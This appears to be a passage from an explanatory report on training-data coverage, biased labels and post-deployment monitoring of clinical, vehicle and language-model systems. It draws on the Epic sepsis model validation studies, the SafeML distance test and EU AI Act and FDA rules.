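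Whether to control for a feature when comparing groups depends on whether it bears on the correct decision. Urgency does, so a comparison limited to urgent messages is fair to both the developer and the groups. Wording does not change whether chest pain is an emergency, so controlling for it can help show where the model fails but cannot justify the gap. Other features, such as message length, are harder to classify. A short message may contain less information, in which case even a doctor would make more mistakes with it, although a doctor could ask another question. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting adjusted comparisons alongside the ordinary ones and using knowledge of the subject to choose the control variables. Publishing both figures lets others judge whether the adjustment was appropriate.

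The Justice Department's concern about race-conscious decisions applies less to this kind of repair than to quotas or separate cut-offs, because the developer can select new training messages by urgency and wording without looking at who sent them. But finding the gap requires some record of group membership, so a developer who avoids such records may never learn that one group bears most of the errors.

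Burrows argues that hiring tools can shut out qualified workers because the data behind them does not sufficiently reflect all workers. The hardest objection to calling this "missing data" is that the neutral name can describe the result of earlier discrimination. In medicine, for example, people may be missing from the records because clinics did not serve them or because staff dismissed their complaints. A shortage can also have a harmless cause, such as a product launching in one region first. Developers cannot tell which explanation is right by counting training examples, so they have to investigate how the data was collected.

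Past discrimination can corrupt labels as well as reduce their number. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels from their analysis. Pfohl and colleagues warn that if a case's chance of entering the data depends on both its outcome and either its inputs or its group, even the best model for that data can fail in the full population. Tests on the same data may not show the problem.

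Suppose that nurses had wrongly dismissed 60 emergencies among the assistant's 600 colloquial training messages labelled routine. The training set would then contain 110 colloquial emergencies, 60 of them with the wrong label. An assistant that reproduced the nurses' decisions perfectly would score 100% on a test set labelled the same way, while missing 55% of colloquial emergencies. Collecting ten times as many messages with labels from the same nurses would not lower that figure. The developer would need independent clinicians to review the old labels, including those on messages marked as routine.

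## Monitoring in hospitals, vehicles and AI services

Researchers who test an alarm decide when the shift begins and know the right answers. Hospitals, carmakers and AI companies have neither advantage, and they don't publish everything they find. Their records are still valuable because some problems appear only when people act on a model's output.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 the medical-records software company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level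 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside AUCs that varied by location from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The evidence doesn't establish that this was a coverage failure. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible causes. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Its developers compared it against outcome labels that were not clinical. It also may not have generalised well to other hospitals. Only the last cause could involve missing training data, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

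Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched to it. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

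| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7–14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But all four systems had fine-tuned the new version on local data, so the study does not show how it performs without that data, which is the most important missing result for judging coverage. Copying thresholds between hospitals is also risky, because a hospital like Michigan that adopted Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

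Readers need the last row of the table to interpret the headline figures. Epic advises against relying on the model during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of the total. The exclusion is reasonable because the model has too little information about these patients, but a hospital that reads only the headline figures could fail to account for almost a third of its sepsis cases.

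Wong and colleagues also compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that it closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. This is weak reassurance for some groups. MetroHealth's "Other" racial category, for example, had only seven sepsis cases, and an AUC of 0.90 based on so few cases has a margin of error of roughly 0.15. The audit also can't show whether any group was rare in the training data, because it measured performance rather than overlap.

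The four health systems are unlikely to be typical, because they had researchers who could run such a study. Hospitals without such researchers are less likely to notice a failure, let alone publish it. The vendor's evidence is even harder to inspect. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version at three sites, but the source Wong and colleagues cite for this is a Microsoft Teams meeting. The study also had no control group of patients treated without alerts, so it can't show whether the model saves lives.

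### When a model changes the records used to check it

A model that influences treatment also influences the data that hospitals use to evaluate it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if organ function worsened around the time of a suspected infection, which they defined by orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, so the patient may meet the definition because of the alert. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy.

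Successful treatment has the opposite effect. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Early treatment prevents it in 80 of them, so these 80 correct alerts are recorded as false alarms. The alerts also lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 90 other patients whose organs are failing for a different reason, and these patients are now counted as sepsis cases. The records therefore show 210 cases, and 21% of the alerts seem correct. This is close to the true 20%, but 170 of the labels are misleading.

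Wong and colleagues argue that the distortion was small in their study because the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. The second reason is fairly convincing, but the first is weaker because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they nearly do in the example. The comparison between versions may also favour the new one, since its alerts were influencing the doctors while the old version ran silently.

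In a further analysis, the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This removes credit for alerts that came after a doctor had acted, but not for alerts that prompted the orders.

The underlying problem is a lack of overlap, in the term's original, causal sense. If doctors treat nearly every patient the model flags, the data contains few untreated patients with high scores, so it can't show what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. A model retrained on these records would learn that patients like the 80 whose sepsis doctors prevented are at low risk, and it might stop flagging them.

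The cleanest solution is to run a model silently before anyone acts on its scores. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Withholding a few alerts at random would restore overlap, but this is hard to justify if the hospital believes the alerts help. An easier option is to compare patients just above and just below the threshold, as in the HIV study described earlier, but we learn little about the sickest patients this way.

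Monitors that check only inputs have the same problem. If alerts lead doctors to order more tests, the patients' records will differ from the training data even if the patients are the same.

### The case for statistical tests after deployment

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that current monitoring is too haphazard to catch such failures. Clinicians often check average performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline, and an average can hide a decline in one subgroup. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. This figure doesn't show how many tools are actually monitored, because hospitals may monitor tools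 whose makers have no plan, and some plans may never be carried out.

Dolin and colleagues want monitoring to consist of formal tests with known error rates. A first set of tests checks whether the data has changed since launch. If it has, a second test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ that the users choose in advance:

performance before launch − performance now > τ.

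If so, the team identifies the affected subgroups, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model.

Stating the tolerance in advance is an improvement, because the hospital must decide how much decline it would accept before seeing the results. The order of the tests is more questionable. If the first test detects a harmful shift 60% of the time and the second detects the resulting decline 80% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds at most 60% of the time, and only 48% if the two are independent. The first test is likely to limit the procedure when the data have many features, where Dolin and colleagues warn that power can be low. A team that already has labels should probably test performance whether or not the inputs have changed.

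Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of labels and the search for affected subgroups as open problems. Bad labels can also make a statistically valid test misleading. A test of the sepsis model can keep its false alarm rate at exactly 5% and still lead to the wrong conclusion, because it counts the 80 patients saved by early treatment as errors.

### Operating conditions for vehicles and aircraft

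Epic's advice about the first hour limits the use of a model to conditions in which it has enough information. Engineers who build automated vehicles and aircraft do this more systematically. They write down the conditions under which a system may be used, called its *operational design domain*. A car's domain might include only motorways in daylight, below a certain speed and without heavy rain. The developer seeks overlap by restricting deployment to match the evidence, rather than by collecting data to match deployment.

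Stating a domain does not guarantee that the training data covers it, because the data may lack many combinations of the permitted conditions. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) go further in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of monitors for systems that interpret images and other sensor data. They call it impossible to validate the complete domain when the data has so many dimensions. The stated domain also leaves out any conditions that nobody anticipated.

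The survey distinguishes several kinds of unfamiliar input because they need different responses. A dog on the road is a *novelty* if the system has no category for dogs, and cleaning the image won't produce the right answer. Fog or a faulty sensor degrades the image, so a backup sensor or noise removal may help. In a *semantic shift*, the system knows the category but not this version of it, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training images came from summer. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that detecting faces instead of whole bodies might help, since faces change less with the season. The system would then rely on a feature that still overlaps between training and deployment. Deliberate attacks, such as lines painted on a road to imitate a lane, are another category.

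Ferreira and colleagues found that earlier surveys focus on detecting unsafe predictions, with much less on what a monitor should require and how the vehicle should respond. Those questions are hard to answer. A factory robot can avoid people by comparing its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. A car that stopped for every obstacle would be nearly unusable, but to distinguish a pedestrian from another vehicle, it needs the same kind of image recognition that the monitor is meant to check.

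The survey's evidence from real roads comes from major companies' *disengagement reports*, which record when automated driving stopped and a person took over. The reports illustrate that weather and light affect perception, but they are poor evidence about coverage because companies choose where to drive. A company that tests mainly in dry, sunny places will report few problems with snow.

### How SafeML compares training and operating data

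The SafeML method checks whether a running system's inputs still resemble its training data. During training, it stores the cumulative distribution of each feature within each class, such as each type of traffic sign. During operation, it collects a batch of inputs, groups them by the class the model assigns and calculates the same distributions. It then measures the distance between the stored and new distributions, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If the distance is small, the system accepts the model's results. If it is slightly too large, the system collects more data, and if it is far too large, the system can hand over to a human operator.

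The original method left users to choose the batch size and the threshold. *Keep your Distance*, by Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, proposes a procedure for choosing both. It sets the batch size with a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. A standard comparison of two averages with 80% power needs about 64 samples per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 1,570 to detect a tenth of a standard deviation. A camera can record 64 frames in a few seconds, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they carry much less information than 64 independent images.

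They set the threshold by measuring how far the model's mistakes on test data lie from the training data, which works only if there are enough mistakes. On a well-known collection of German traffic signs, their network was 99.73% accurate, which leaves 27 errors per 10,000 signs. To get more errors, they treated one type of sign as outside the model's scope, which lowered accuracy to 97.5%. They also tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with cautious, moderate and dangerous driving styles. Misclassified cases were highly dissimilar to the training data, as the method requires. But a missing type of sign is easier to detect than a type with a few examples, and neither test involved vehicles in service.

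Comparing one feature at a time can miss combinations of features that appear in deployment but not in training. Suppose 20% of a car's training images are from dry nights, 20% from rainy days and the rest from dry days. In operation, the shares are 10% dry nights, 10% rainy days, 10% rainy nights and 70% dry days. Night and rain each still account for 20% of the images, so neither feature appears to have changed, but 10% of the images now come from rainy nights, which the training data lacks entirely. Checking each class separately would help only if the shift affected some classes more than others. A classifier-based density ratio could detect the new combination if the classifier had enough images to learn from.

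### Language models and real traffic

For a language-model service, the equivalent check would compare training and test prompts with real traffic, separately for each language and user group. Outside researchers have done parts of this, for example in Seegmiller and Preum's study of WildChat prompts and the *Script Gap* tests on real health messages. Neither study shows whether any developer compares its own training data with its traffic. Outsiders would find that comparison hard to make because they usually have access to neither.

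Counting training data by language would not be enough, because most of the Hindi messages in *Script Gap* were romanized. A developer could truthfully report a large amount of Hindi training data even if nearly all of it were in native script, and readers could not tell that romanized Hindi was poorly covered. A useful disclosure would break the figures down by language and script, and state how much of each group's traffic exceeds a given density ratio.

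The developer would also have to decide what counts as training data. Colloquial Hindi might be common in a language model's general training text but almost absent from its preference data. The reward model would then have little basis for scoring answers to messages in colloquial Hindi. Comparing users' messages with the combined data would hide this gap.

Practice in medicine offers little guidance. Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their proposal because they consider monitoring unsolved even for models that make simple predictions.

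### What the rules require

European and American rules for high-risk AI both cover representative data and monitoring, but none of the provisions described here explicitly requires a developer to measure overlap for each subgroup after deployment.

*Article 10* of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. Where applicable, the data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. It must also take account of the place and setting of use. Developers have to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The article sets no threshold and names no measure, so it is unclear whether the medical-advice assistant's 50 urgent, colloquial messages would be enough.

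The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 10. The article mentions neither overlap nor subgroups, so it is unclear whether providers must keep comparing the training data with current users. One could argue that they must, because data that represented the users at launch may no longer do so, but a provider could reply that Article 10 concerns how a system is developed. The Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, which could settle the question.

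Article 10 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed it that year through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems of a type already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. This rule fits coverage poorly, because coverage can deteriorate without any change in design. If the assistant launched before the deadline and group B joined afterwards, the assistant would remain exempt.

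The amendments make it easier to look for gaps between groups. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. This requirement suits a one-off audit better than continuous monitoring, which needs group records for as long as the system is in use.

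Cars and aircraft fall under a separate part of the Act, and Articles 10 and 72 do not apply to them directly. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning already treats a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, meaning the operating conditions the system is designed for. This is close to requiring overlap, but across conditions such as weather and altitude instead of groups of people.

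The US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. According to MedTech Dive, it recommends evaluating performance across subgroups of the intended users and warns that changes in patient populations can affect a model. It also says manufacturers should generally have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. A manufacturer that combined the two recommendations would monitor each subgroup's performance, but not necessarily its overlap with the training data. FDA guidance is not binding, and this document was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

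The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device in advance so that it doesn't have to seek new approval for each one. Such a plan could include retraining on data from groups that monitoring has shown to be poorly covered, which would shorten the time between detecting a gap and fixing it.

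The rules for devices based on generative AI, which could include the medical-advice assistant, are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before they reach the market and monitor them afterwards. It plans to draft guidance on generative AI during the 2027 fiscal year.
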